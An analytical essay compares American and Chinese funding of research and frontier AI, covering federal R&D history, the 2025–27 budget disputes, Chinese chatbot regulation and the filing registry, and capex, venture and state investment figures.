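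China's "tech crackdown" may have pushed some money towards the technologies the state preferred. In a forum published by DigiChina, a lecturer at Leiden University objected to the phrase because the campaign hardly touched robotics, semiconductors or corporate software. Venture capital investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021, the campaign's most intense year. *AI-tocracy* suggests that a regime's own need for AI could make it more willing to protect the property of AI companies, and the campaign's main targets were consumer platforms, not police suppliers. But they included Alibaba, which later developed the Qwen language models, so the campaign did not spare every company that would matter to frontier AI.

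Regulation can deter investors in democracies too, and Rong and colleagues cite similar side effects from European and Californian privacy laws. They describe Chinese enforcement as faster and stricter, which gives companies less time to adapt. Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou (2024), in *The Short-Run Effects of the Cybersecurity Law on Venture Capital Investment*, found that an earlier Chinese law, enacted in 2016 and enforced from 2017, also caused a sizeable drop in venture funding.

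### From faces to language models

The contracts in these studies date from 2019 or earlier, before companies sold chatbots to the public. Facial recognition suited the argument unusually well because the police owned the best training data and were also a major customer. General-purpose language models learn mostly from text and code, so street video adds little, and their developers need far more computing power. Luong found a gap in computation between xAI and Alibaba, which suggests a shortage of computing power that police data cannot relieve.

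Language models also create a political problem that police facial recognition systems don't, because chatbots answer anyone who asks them a question. In July 2023 China issued rules requiring chatbots' output to represent "core socialist values" (explained in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk). *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes AI safety in China as a form of political control and examines how Chinese models censor politically sensitive images.

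Developers have to file any public chatbot with the regulators before launch. According to a commercial guide from Tech Jack Solutions, which is a weaker source than the regulations themselves, they need a test set of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, plus two separate banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. They also need a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which they update weekly. The whole process takes three to six months, according to the guide. If a model stays competitive for only a year, a delay of that length could take up a quarter to a half of its useful life, though a developer can do some of the work during training.

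These rules haven't stopped companies from launching models. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 446 services completed the national filing in 2025, bringing the total to 748. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). That is 497 new filings in ten months, more than in all of 2025. Applications that call an already filed model need only a local registration, and the number of these rose from 435 to 955 over the same ten months.

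The registry is better evidence of how many companies enter the market than of how good their models are. It includes models adapted from existing open ones as well as models trained from scratch, and it leaves out any that developers abandoned or weakened to satisfy the censors. No one has measured how much censorship reduces the abilities of Chinese models, or how much investment it deters. Hundreds of companies can clearly bear the burden, but it could still be significant for the few labs competing at the frontier.

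Political control doesn't seem to drive most AI development in China. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025 and concluded that private companies lead development, while local governments compete to attract them with public money. But the registry covers only services for the public, so it would miss models that the police use internally.

Karpa and colleagues describe how deep learning had already begun to replace the thousands of people who censored the Chinese internet by hand, making censorship cheaper and harder to notice. A language model that reads posts for the censors is as useful to the regime as a camera that recognises faces. But a government doesn't need to pay for frontier AI to sort posts, because less capable models can do it.

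## The American record: public surges, cuts and private money

The United States has held congressional elections every two years throughout its time as the world's leading funder of research. If elections make governments abandon long projects, the effect should be visible in its federal research budget. That budget has risen and fallen sharply since the Second World War, but foreign threats and fiscal pressure explain most of the swings better than changes of president do.

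### From wartime contracts to the 1964 peak

Before World War II the federal government paid for little research outside farming and its own military laboratories. During the war it hired universities and companies to develop radar, mass-produced penicillin and the atomic bomb. The bomb cost about $2 billion. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran much of this effort, urged the government to keep funding basic research in peacetime. Congress took five years to agree on how to do this, and in 1950 it founded the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research.

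The standard figures on federal research spending come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency. Its *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* shows that spending rose from $20.7 billion in 1953 to $83.1 billion in 1966, in 2017 dollars. The Korean War and the nuclear arms race had already doubled spending by 1957, though the rise is usually credited to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October of that year.

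Federal research funding peaked at 1.86% of GDP in 1964, according to NCSES. Wagner's *China Surpasses US in Research Spending* reports that it had fallen to about 0.66% by 2021. After inflation, the funding itself rose 89% between 1964 and 2024, but the economy grew more than fivefold.

### Three long slumps

Real federal spending has had three long declines. The table, calculated from the NCSES series, shows the size of each and who lost funding.

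| Decline | All federal research funding | Paid to businesses | Paid to universities | Total passed its old peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–75 | −20% | −39% | +10% | 1983 |
| 1987–2000 | −16% | −57% | +61% | 2003 |
| 2009–16 | −15% | −45% | −1% | 2024 (estimate) |

Each time, federal funding took 15 to 17 years to pass its old peak, at least as long as a fifteen-year programme would run. But the declines were shallow compared with those in the autocracies. China's government science budget, for example, fell by 59% in two years after the Great Leap Forward.

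Businesses, mostly defence and space contractors, lost by far the most federal funding. Federal funding for university research was much steadier, although it fell by 12% between 2011 and 2014.

The first decline began midway through Lyndon Johnson's presidency, and the second midway through Ronald Reagan's. The third began when the temporary stimulus that followed the financial crisis ran out. Elections did matter in that case, because Republicans won the House of Representatives in 2010 and pressed for the spending caps that Congress adopted in 2011.

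### Apollo, defence and a cancelled collider

President Kennedy committed the country to a Moon landing in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit. NASA received about 4.4% of federal spending in 1966, and its astronauts landed in 1969. By then the Apollo programme had continued through two presidential elections and a change of party, even though most polls in the 1960s found no majority who thought it was worth the cost.

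The race with the Soviet Union sustained Apollo, and winning it removed the main reason to continue. NASA's budget had already been falling since 1966, partly because the most expensive building work was finished and partly because the government needed money for the Vietnam War and Johnson's social programmes. In 1970 NASA cancelled the last three planned landings, and by the mid-1970s it received about 1% of federal spending. Still, the United States paid for its Moon programme until it succeeded, while the Soviet leadership gave up after four failed rocket tests. The United States was also much richer, so this one contest is weak evidence about the effect of regime type.

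Defence research has continued under every president since 1945, but its budget has risen and fallen sharply. Federal payments to businesses for research, a rough guide to defence contracts, rose by 67% between 1980 and 1987 and then fell by more than half by 2000. The loss of the Soviet rival explains this fall better than the local interests of members of Congress, who defend contracts that bring jobs to their districts. Those interests can't explain it, because the contractors were in much the same districts before and after the Cold War.

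Congress has also abandoned a big project partway through, as the autocratic advantage claim predicts. In 1993 it cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas, after the government had spent about $2 billion. The expected cost had roughly doubled, to more than $11 billion. Many states had supported the collider while they hoped to host it, and some lost interest once Texas was chosen. A ruler who didn't need those states' votes could have finished it, although it might not have been worth the cost.

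### Strategic Computing and the AI winters

In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion on machine intelligence over ten years. Fear of competition from Japan, which had recently begun a national "Fifth Generation" computer project, helped DARPA win the money from Congress. The agency promised the army a vehicle that could drive itself, the air force an electronic assistant for pilots and the navy a system for managing battles, which gave each service a reason to support the initiative.

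These goals were far beyond the technology of the 1980s. In 1987 Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office and cut AI projects that he considered unpromising. Over the next few years the initiative's money moved towards faster computers. Reagan was president both when the programme began and when Schwartz took over, so a change of government can't explain the cuts.

AI researchers call such withdrawals of funding "AI winters". An earlier one came after a 1966 report to American agencies found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. In Britain, a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 led the government to cut its support. Private investors lost patience too. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and many of their manufacturers failed.

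Disappointing results ended these programmes, and an autocrat might have reacted the same way. Japan's government had a reputation for long-term planning, but its project wound down in 1992 without reaching its main goals. More patience would have helped only if the funder had backed the right method. Much of the money in the 1980s went to expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, whereas today's frontier models are neural networks, which learn from data.

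Neural-network research survived partly because it had more than one possible funder. From 2004, the Canadian research institute CIFAR supported a group led by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the method's pioneers, when few others were interested. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, a scientist whose ministry lost interest had few other sources of funding.

### Promised doublings

Congress funds research in two steps. An authorisation sets out how much an agency may receive, and an appropriation provides the money. A member can vote for a generous authorisation without having to fund it, so authorisations are a poor guide to spending.

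*An Analysis of Efforts to Double Federal Funding for Physical Sciences*, a Congressional Research Service report, describes President George W. Bush's 2006 proposal to double the combined budgets of the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy's Office of Science and the federal standards laboratories within ten years. A 2007 law authorised increases fast enough to double them in seven years, and a 2010 law extended this to about eleven. By 2015 the budgets had grown by 33%. At that rate, doubling would take more than 21 years. Inflation accounted for roughly half of the growth.

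The 2007 law had broad support in both parties, and President Obama at first kept the ten-year target, so partisan disagreement over the goal doesn't explain the failure. Opponents objected mainly to higher spending at a time of large deficits, and some argued that scarce money produces stronger research proposals. The authorisations expired after 2013, and CRS's *Revisiting the Doubling Effort* found that repeated attempts to renew them had failed. Between 2006 and 2013, funding for basic research in the physical sciences and engineering grew by 3.6% a year at the agencies chosen for doubling, compared with 4.9% at the other agencies.

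Congress kept a promise of this kind when it roughly doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, between 1998 and 2003. The government had budget surpluses for most of that time, and patients' groups lobbied for the money, while physicists had no comparable group of voters supporting them.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 repeated the pattern on a larger scale. It authorised $81 billion for NSF over five years, citing competition in technology. CRS's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) lists the authorised amounts, in billions of dollars:

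| Budget year | Authorised | Appropriated | Share provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15.6 | 9.06 | 58% |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 9.06 | 54% |
| 2026 | 17.8 | 8.75 | 49% |

Over the three years, NSF received about 54% of the funding the law authorized. China's 863 Program apparently received 57% of its approved budget, so both democratic and authoritarian governments can approve more money than they provide.

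Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, calculates that NSF's 2026 budget is worth almost exactly what it was in 2006, despite four laws meant to double it. He adds that each law gave NSF new duties whether or not its funding increased. Widder has advocated for the agency for much of his career, but Congressional Research Service figures also show its real budget declining since 2020.

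Chip manufacturers did much better, because the 2022 act itself appropriated about $52.7 billion for semiconductors. Factories bring jobs to particular places, such as Arizona, Ohio and New York, and voters had just seen the risks of depending on foreign suppliers during the pandemic chip shortage. President Trump attacked the programme after he returned to office in 2025, but Congress did not repeal it, and most of the investment stayed in place. His administration instead changed the terms, converting unpaid grants to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company.

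### The cuts of 2025 and the fight over 2026 and 2027

The OECD estimates that the American government's research budget fell by 7.9% in real terms in 2025. If spending fell by as much, it would be the largest one-year drop in the NCSES series, exceeding the 6.5% drop in 1970. Spending can differ from the budget, however, because agencies may spend money after the year for which Congress provided it.

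Congress funded 2025 at the same level as 2024, yet the official estimate of research funding fell from $202.3 billion to $192.2 billion, or 5% before inflation, according to CRS's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). CRS could not determine why. Some of the 2024 total may have been left over from earlier years, or the administration may have moved money from research to other activities. In one documented case, Trump cancelled $234 million for NSF's large research equipment by rejecting Congress's description of it as emergency spending.

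For the 2026 budget year, which began in October 2025, the White House asked for some of the deepest cuts in the history of American civilian science. Congress rejected most of them. AGU (2026), the American Geophysical Union, compares the figures, given here in billions of dollars:

| Agency | 2025 | White House request for 2026 | Final 2026 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 9.06 | 3.90 | 8.75 | −3% |
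| NASA science | 7.33 | 3.90 | 7.25 | −1% |
| Energy Department's Office of Science | 8.24 | 7.09 | 8.40 | +2% |

NIH also received about 1% more than in 2025, and defence research 3% more. Within the defence total, funding for basic research fell about 5% while funding for applied research rose 15%, according to *NIH and most science agencies funded for FY2026*, a summary from STM, an association of scientific publishers.

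The White House tried to protect AI, requesting $655 million for it at NSF, 3% more than in 2024. But it also wanted to cut the agency's computer science directorate by 65%, which is hard to reconcile with that aim because the directorate funds much of the country's academic computer science.

Local interests helped to defeat the cuts, as senators from small states may defend their universities even if they care little about the research. The NSF's EPSCoR programme reserves money for states that usually win few research grants. The White House asked for $108 million for it, a cut of 57%, but the appropriations committees of both chambers backed at least $250 million.

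A similar dispute over the 2027 budget is unresolved. The White House again proposed sharp cuts to civilian science. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* notes that it also proposed cutting basic and applied defence research by $4 billion while raising the whole defence budget by 42%. House appropriators backed cuts of 20% to NSF and 17% to NASA's science programmes, while the Senate's drafts modestly increased funding for both (McKenzie 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* justifies NASA's $24.9 billion partly by the need to beat China to the Moon. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December 2026, which puts the decision after the midterm elections (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*).

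In both years the Senate defended NSF more strongly than the House did, which fits Filippetti and Vezzani's finding that countries with a second chamber fund more research. An American president needs the approval of both chambers to halve a science budget, whereas Mao could do so without a vote. Needing both chambers also makes it hard to double a budget, so American research budgets tend to stay close to the previous year's.

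Widder reports that NSF has lost about a third of its staff since January 2025, and that the White House fired the agency's entire governing board in April 2026. After these losses, NSF may struggle to choose good projects, even with 97% of its old budget.

### Companies replace the government as the main funder

Business funding overtook federal funding in the 1980s, according to NSF's *New report shows that business R&D funding dominates*. By 2024 companies paid for 75% of American research and the federal government for 19%, figures that Agarwal, in *U.S. Strengths in Science Persist, But China’s Momentum Is Growing*, takes from the National Science Board. Combined with the GDP shares, they show how far the source of the money has shifted:

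| Who paid, as a share of GDP | 1964 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 1.86% | 0.65% |
| Everyone else, mostly companies | About 0.9% | About 2.75% |
| Total | About 2.8% | 3.4% |

The 1964 total follows from ITIF (2026), which reports that American research intensity rose by 22% between the two years. ITIF also gives a much smaller rise for business, from 1.9% to 2.6% of GDP. Its business figures appear to count the research that companies carried out, much of which the government paid for in 1964.

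Between 2014 and 2024, companies supplied about 88% of the real increase in American research funding. Their contribution grew every year, including 2020, while federal funding fell in two of those ten years. Before adjusting for inflation, total research spending has fallen only twice since 1953, by 0.2% in 2002 after the collapse of internet shares and by 0.5% in 2009 during the financial crisis.

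Total spending is high, but what it funds has changed. Companies mostly pay for development, which turns existing knowledge into products, and basic research made up only 15% of American research spending in 2023. CSIS argues that private money cannot replace federal support, because companies rarely have a reason to fund work with no foreseeable commercial use. Wagner adds that companies have published less of their research over the past four decades.

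AI is a partial exception. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. Congressional appropriators proposed only $25 million to $30 million for a 2026 pilot scheme to give researchers access to AI computing, a tiny fraction of what technology firms spend on data centres.

### Democracy, markets or wealth?

Democracy alone can't explain the growth in private funding, because the United States was a democracy throughout. Companies and other non-federal funders spent about 0.9% of GDP on research in 1964 and later spent three times that share.

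Changes in market rules fit the timing better. In 1979 regulators made it easier for pension funds to invest in venture capital, which finances young, risky companies. In 1980 Congress let universities own patents on inventions that came from federally funded research, and in 1981 it created a tax credit for company research. But software and biotechnology were also becoming large industries around then, so companies might have increased their research spending even without these changes.

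Wealth explains less of the difference in countries' research spending than one might expect. The European Union is rich but spends 2.1% of GDP on research, while South Korea spends 5.1% despite having a lower income per person than the United States or Germany. The size of the American economy matters more for frontier AI. A company with a huge home market can spread the cost of a model over more customers, and the 3.4% of GDP that the United States spends on research comes to about a trillion dollars.

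According to Agarwal, American companies attracted 60% of the world's venture capital in 2024 and Chinese companies 12%, which left 28% for all other countries, including every other democracy. The American share was far larger than the country's 29% share of the world's research. This is rough evidence that free elections are not enough to attract venture capital, since Europe and Japan should otherwise have much more of it.

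Companies carry out almost the same share of research in China as in the United States, so business research does not require democracy. But China's share of world venture capital is far below its 30% share of world research. This could reflect investors' fear of the state after its campaign against technology firms, and American limits on investment in Chinese technology may also have contributed.

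These comparisons suggest that markets and property rights are the more direct cause, and that the size of the economy multiplies their effect. Democracy may still help by protecting the courts and contracts that investors rely on, as selectorate theory suggests. The American record can't show how much democracy contributes on its own, because the country has had elections, strong property rights and a large economy throughout.

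Private funding also depends on earlier public spending. Apollo bought more than half of the integrated circuits that American companies made in 1963, when few other customers could afford them. The federal government still pays for 52% of research at American universities, which trained many of the people now working in companies' AI laboratories. A doctorate takes five years or more, so companies might not notice the effect of today's cuts until the 2030s.

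## What the United States and China spend on frontier AI

Four American companies plan to spend nearly four times as much on capital projects in 2026 as the federal government spent on research in 2025. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the companies' guidance: about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. Most of the money will go on data centres and the chips inside them.

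Besides this capital expenditure (capex), frontier AI gets money from investors, who buy stakes in AI companies, and from governments. The three overlap, so adding them together counts some money twice. For example, if someone invests a dollar in OpenAI, and OpenAI uses it to rent computing power from Microsoft, Microsoft may spend that dollar on a data centre.

### Three kinds of money

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the usual source for private investment, counts funding rounds at AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. In 2025 American companies raised $285.9 billion and Chinese companies $12.4 billion, a ratio of 23 to 1. China still ranked second worldwide, ahead of every democracy except the United States. The ratio in 2024 was about 12 to 1, as implied by the report's growth rates of 160% for the United States and 32% for China.

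AI companies in both countries have raised far more in 2026. Chinese AI start-ups raised $16.2 billion in the first quarter, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (2026), while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone raised about $172 billion. The two figures come from different datasets, so the comparison is rough.

The best source on Chinese capex is *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026 by the research firm Rhodium Group. Rhodium surveyed 13 companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and the three state telecoms operators, and expects AI capex to rise by 103% in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). ByteDance, TikTok's owner, is not among the 13, but Rhodium names it as the largest source of the growth, so the total seems to cover more than the companies surveyed. Caixin (2026) reports that Moody's,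 the credit rating agency, forecasts $140–165 billion a year for 2026 and 2027.

Some of the earlier capex figures in the table are calculated from other numbers. Fitzgerald calculates that the four American companies' spending of $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 equals 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which gives about $250 billion for that year. Tom's Hardware (2026) puts their 2025 total at about $410 billion. Rhodium Group's growth rates imply Chinese capex of about 459 billion yuan ($64 billion) in 2025 and 345 billion yuan ($48 billion) in 2024, at 7.2 yuan to the dollar.

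| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, United States | 110 | 286 | 172 in the first quarter (three labs) |
| Private investment, China | 9 | 12 | 16 in the first quarter |
| Capex, four American companies | 250 | 410 | 720–740 (planned) |
| Capex, Chinese companies | 48 | 64 | 139 (forecast) |
| State money, United States | 1.7 (yearly average of AI contracts and grants, 2013–24) | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
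| State money, China | 7.7 (yearly average from guidance funds, 2000–23) | 22 (full size of two new national funds) | 298 (full size of a computing plan in draft) |

The state rows are much less reliable than the others because they mix yearly averages with the total size of multi-year funds and leave out military programmes in both countries.

Rhodium Group estimates the American build-out at about $800 billion for 2026 and China's at 15–20% of that. Relative to GDP, the United States spends about four times as much as China, roughly 2.7% against 0.7%. The gap is smaller after adjusting for lower Chinese prices. If half of the 932 billion yuan went on chips at world prices, and half went on land, buildings and wages and is converted at the purchasing power rate of about 3.5 yuan to the dollar, Chinese spending would be worth about $203 billion, or a quarter of the American total.

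### How Chinese state money enters

Those who think autocracies have an advantage could object that these totals leave out Chinese state spending. Stanford HAI warns that its private investment figures understate Chinese spending because they exclude government guidance funds. These funds invested an estimated $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. According to SCCEI, the money comes from tax revenue, land sales and state-owned partners, so a weak property market reduces one of its sources.

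A national guidance fund rarely picks companies itself. Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes a chain in which the national fund gives money to regional funds, which give it to smaller funds that private venture capitalists usually run. Each level is supposed to attract private money alongside the state's. In 2025 the government set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan and a venture capital guidance fund of 100 billion, which it hopes will draw in a trillion yuan altogether.

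Most of this money goes to hardware. Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Rhodium Group report, reports that since 2023 guidance funds and other government investment vehicles have supplied 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers, and mostly state-owned banks another 14%. It puts the share of direct government investment in AI cloud services at about 30% and reports that private capital dominates the funding of models and applications.

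The Chinese state also spends through companies it owns. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom build data centres, but Rhodium Group's figure of 932 billion yuan already includes their capital spending, so adding it again would count it twice.

Cheap credit is harder to see in the spending totals. According to Huxiu, Tencent's long-term yuan loans had a median interest rate of 2.8% in 2025, while the five largest American cloud companies paid an average of about 4.4% on their long-term bonds. If Chinese companies borrowed the entire 932 billion yuan, that difference of 1.6 percentage points would save them about 15 billion yuan a year. Not all of the saving would be a subsidy, since low rates also reflect weak demand for loans. Rhodium Group's *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* (2026) explains that Chinese banks are finding fewer customers willing to pay more than 3%, and that state-owned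 companies can press them hardest for low rates.

State banks have also started making "token loans" based on how much computing an AI company uses. Caixin's *Chinese Banks Launch ‘Token Loans’ to Fund AI Firms* (2026) reports that a borrower typically gets several million yuan, far too little to train a frontier model.

Some provinces' electricity discounts for data centres could be worth more than the cheap loans. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts just over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China. Running all of it at full power for a year would use about 210 billion kilowatt-hours. An assumed discount of 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour would then be worth 63 billion yuan. The true value must be lower, because few data centres run at full power all year and many get no discount.

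### How much would have to be hidden?

To match American capital spending in 2026, China would have to spend another $660 billion, or about 4.4 trillion yuan. That is more than China spent on all research in 2025, and over three times what its central and local governments spent on science. The cheap loans and power in the two calculations above come to 78 billion yuan, less than 2% of the gap.

The largest known state plan would not close the gap either. The Business Times' *China prepares two trillion yuan plan to fund nationwide AI build-out* (2026) reports that in June government agencies were drafting this plan for a network of linked computing hubs. Even if the agencies spent all 2 trillion yuan in one year, and none of it went through companies Rhodium Group already counts, more than half of the gap would remain.

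The gap in private investment supports the same conclusion: American private investment in AI exceeded China's by about $273 billion in 2025. Chinese government guidance funds put an average of $7.7 billion a year into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The funds grew over time, so that average understates their investment in recent years. But even if they had invested five times that average in 2025, China's combined private and guidance-fund investment would have been about $51 billion, 18% of the American figure.

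China could still be hiding a large military AI programme, but it could hardly hide one costing trillions of yuan a year, because that would need millions of advanced chips that Chinese companies are struggling to obtain.

China looks stronger when measured by buildings and power supply than by spending. Everlyn and colleagues put American data centre capacity at 56 gigawatts, so China has about 43% as much, compared with 15–20% of the spending. Capacity includes older data centres that do ordinary computing, and chips account for much of the cost of new ones. Still, if China obtained more chips, it would already have many places to put them. The same analysts report that estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15, so any single figure is uncertain.

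### Causes other than regime type

American export controls are the most obvious rival explanation. In 2025 Tencent's capex fell because it couldn't get enough AI chips. Alibaba was better placed because it can produce its own chips and has more access to data centres abroad. In 2026 SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, supplied more chips, and Chinese companies appeared to get easier access to Nvidia's H200. Rhodium Group expects growth in AI capex to rise from 33% to 103%. China's regime was the same in both years, so the supply of chips explains the change much better than regime type does.

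Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that Chinese labs also blame the shortage of computing power for holding them back. The labs get around the controls by smuggling chips, renting computing power from foreign providers and training on the outputs of American models, but Washington can make each of these harder. In November 2026 it moved to stop Chinese companies from renting data centres abroad full of Nvidia chips, and Tencent and Alibaba warned that this would slow their growth in AI.

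Money may matter more than chips in the long run. *China’s AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes a New York Times interview with Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium Group report, in which he said that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive". DeepSeek's founder has said, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models."

Leia Wang disagrees, arguing that a lack of funding is not what limits Chinese AI companies. The disagreement is partly about which companies they mean. Large amounts of state money go to young companies in fashionable fields, such as the more than 150 makers of humanoid robots. A lab that wants to train a frontier model needs far more money, and guidance funds have mostly spent on hardware.

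American companies can also borrow from much deeper markets. The five largest cloud companies raised a net $163 billion in debt in the first half of 2026, mainly by selling long-term bonds, according to Rhodium Group. Chinese technology companies hardly use bonds. They rely on bank loans, which require less public disclosure, and on selling shares.

The share of Chinese venture deals, by value, that involved foreign investors fell from 54.8% in 2018 to about 20% in 2023. Leia Wang attributes this to rising US-China tension and American limits on investment, while China's campaign against technology companies hurt domestic funding. Regime type therefore affects venture funding, although it is far from the only influence.

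Revenue may be the most important difference. All Chinese AI models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year, compared with $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic. Chinese companies are spending about $13 on capex this year for every dollar their models earn. American companies are spending less than $8 for every dollar OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and less still if Google's model revenue is counted. Chinese companies are thus investing more aggressively relative to their model revenue, but they spend less in total because they have much less revenue.

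Chinese customers use AI heavily but pay little for it. Huxiu cites estimates that a standard task costs between 4 and 50 cents on most Chinese frontier models and $2 to $4 on the best version of Claude. Alibaba's cloud business had a profit margin of about 10% in the first half of 2026, while Amazon's had 39%. Fierce competition partly explains the low prices and margins. Local governments and private investors crowded into AI after ChatGPT appeared, and by mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models.

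Finally, the Chinese government's AI Plus initiative prioritizes using AI over inventing it, which is a reasonable basis for spending less on training. But Goujon and colleagues attribute this approach largely to the export controls. A government that can't get enough chips has good reason to prefer a strategy that needs fewer of them, so its stated preference isn't a fully separate cause of lower training spending.

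No one can separate these causes well enough to calculate how much of the gap regime type explains. China would face the chip controls and the low prices under any ruler. But the figures rule out the strong form of the level claim, that an autocrat's power to direct capital makes his country outspend a democracy on frontier technology.

### American spending under strain

Autocracies could still have an advantage in keeping AI spending steady. American AI spending has risen very fast, and several things could now make it fall.

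In late October 2026, fears about AI capex helped to erase $1 trillion from the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). The five largest cloud companies have little spare cash left. Their free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capex, fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. Google's parent, Alphabet, then reported free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion for the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

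Borrowing can cover the shortfall for as long as investors are willing to lend. In February investors placed orders for nearly $5 of bonds for every dollar the big technology companies offered. By July orders had fallen below $2 for every dollar offered, Huxiu reports.

Smaller companies that rent out AI chips are in more danger. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia had made up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments to support new data centres, including promises to pay the rent if a tenant defaults. In one October week, shares in three of these smaller companies fell by 15–20%, and the yield on bonds issued by one of them, CoreWeave, passed 15%. Nvidia is in effect insuring its own customers, so a slump in AI would reduce its sales while also exposing it to losses on its guarantees. Nandlall (2026), in *Nvidia, post-Huang*, thinks that if smaller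 providers can't get funding, computing capacity could shift to the largest cloud companies. That shift wouldn't necessarily reduce the total amount built.

Voters are the kind of threat to sustained investment that the autocratic advantage claim describes. *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition* (Wu, 2026) contrasts growing resistance in Western countries since mid-2026 with continued building in China. Data centres bring noise and heavy electricity demand to their neighbours, while most of the benefits go elsewhere. Where those neighbours elect the officials who issue permits, they can block construction. After the Democrats won November's midterm elections, Reuters reported that investors feared the result would slow data centre construction.

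So far, none of this has reduced spending. The four largest companies' plans for 2026 totalled $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. Microsoft cut $5 billion from its plans, which it attributed to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Third-quarter spending was 84% higher than a year earlier. Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, a study of Anthropic's expansion for the research group Epoch AI, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing.

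However, companies set their 2026 plans before the worst of the sell-off and can't easily cancel a half-built data centre, so their spending in 2027 and 2028 will be a better test. A fall would be stronger evidence of pressure from financial markets than from elections, since their shareholders and lenders were worried well before anyone voted.

### Chinese spending under strain

Chinese companies have a similar cash problem. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Much of their income comes from advertising and online shopping, and Chinese households are spending cautiously.

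The independent labs depend on the stock market. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 they raised 179 billion, including money from share sales. But Stan reports that the STAR 50, an index of Chinese technology shares, has fallen 43% since late July. If investors stop buying, a lab that spends more than it earns and has few assets to offer a bank as security has no obvious other source of funding.

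Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) reports that an official Chinese Communist Party publication warned in November 2026 about investment in data centres without enough demand. Leia Wang reports that many data centres built since 2023 have stood idle or run at 20–30% of capacity, that developers have scrapped more than 100 projects, and that the state planning agency has tightened its approval rules. Everlyn and colleagues reject the common belief that Chinese data centres are empty. Both accounts could be partly right, because a badly placed centre full of old chips may have no customers while companies compete for space in a good one.

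Debt is also building up in less visible places. In the first half of 2026, 54.3% of new computing centre projects involved leasing finance, in which a leasing company owns the equipment and the operator pays to use it. When one such operator in Sichuan went bankrupt, 15 leasing companies lost money.

Longer records give some idea of which country's funding is steadier. The data company PitchBook (2026) has yearly figures for venture capital investment in Chinese AI:

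| Year | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 17.9 |
| 2019 | 10.6 |
| 2021 | 23.3 |
| 2023 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 10.5 |

Investment in China fell by 41% from 2018 to 2019 and by 67% from 2021 to 2023. Worldwide private investment in AI, most of it American, fell by 28% from 2021 to 2023, according to Stanford HAI. The two sources define investment differently, but the difference is large and counts against the claim that investment is steadier in China. China's campaign against technology companies and the departure of foreign investors both contributed to the fall there.

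By 2024, when private fundraising was at its weakest, state-owned investors supplied 82% of the new money committed to Chinese venture funds. An autocracy that can replace frightened private investors has an advantage in a downturn, but the yearly totals show that the Chinese state's money didn't make up for the private money lost.

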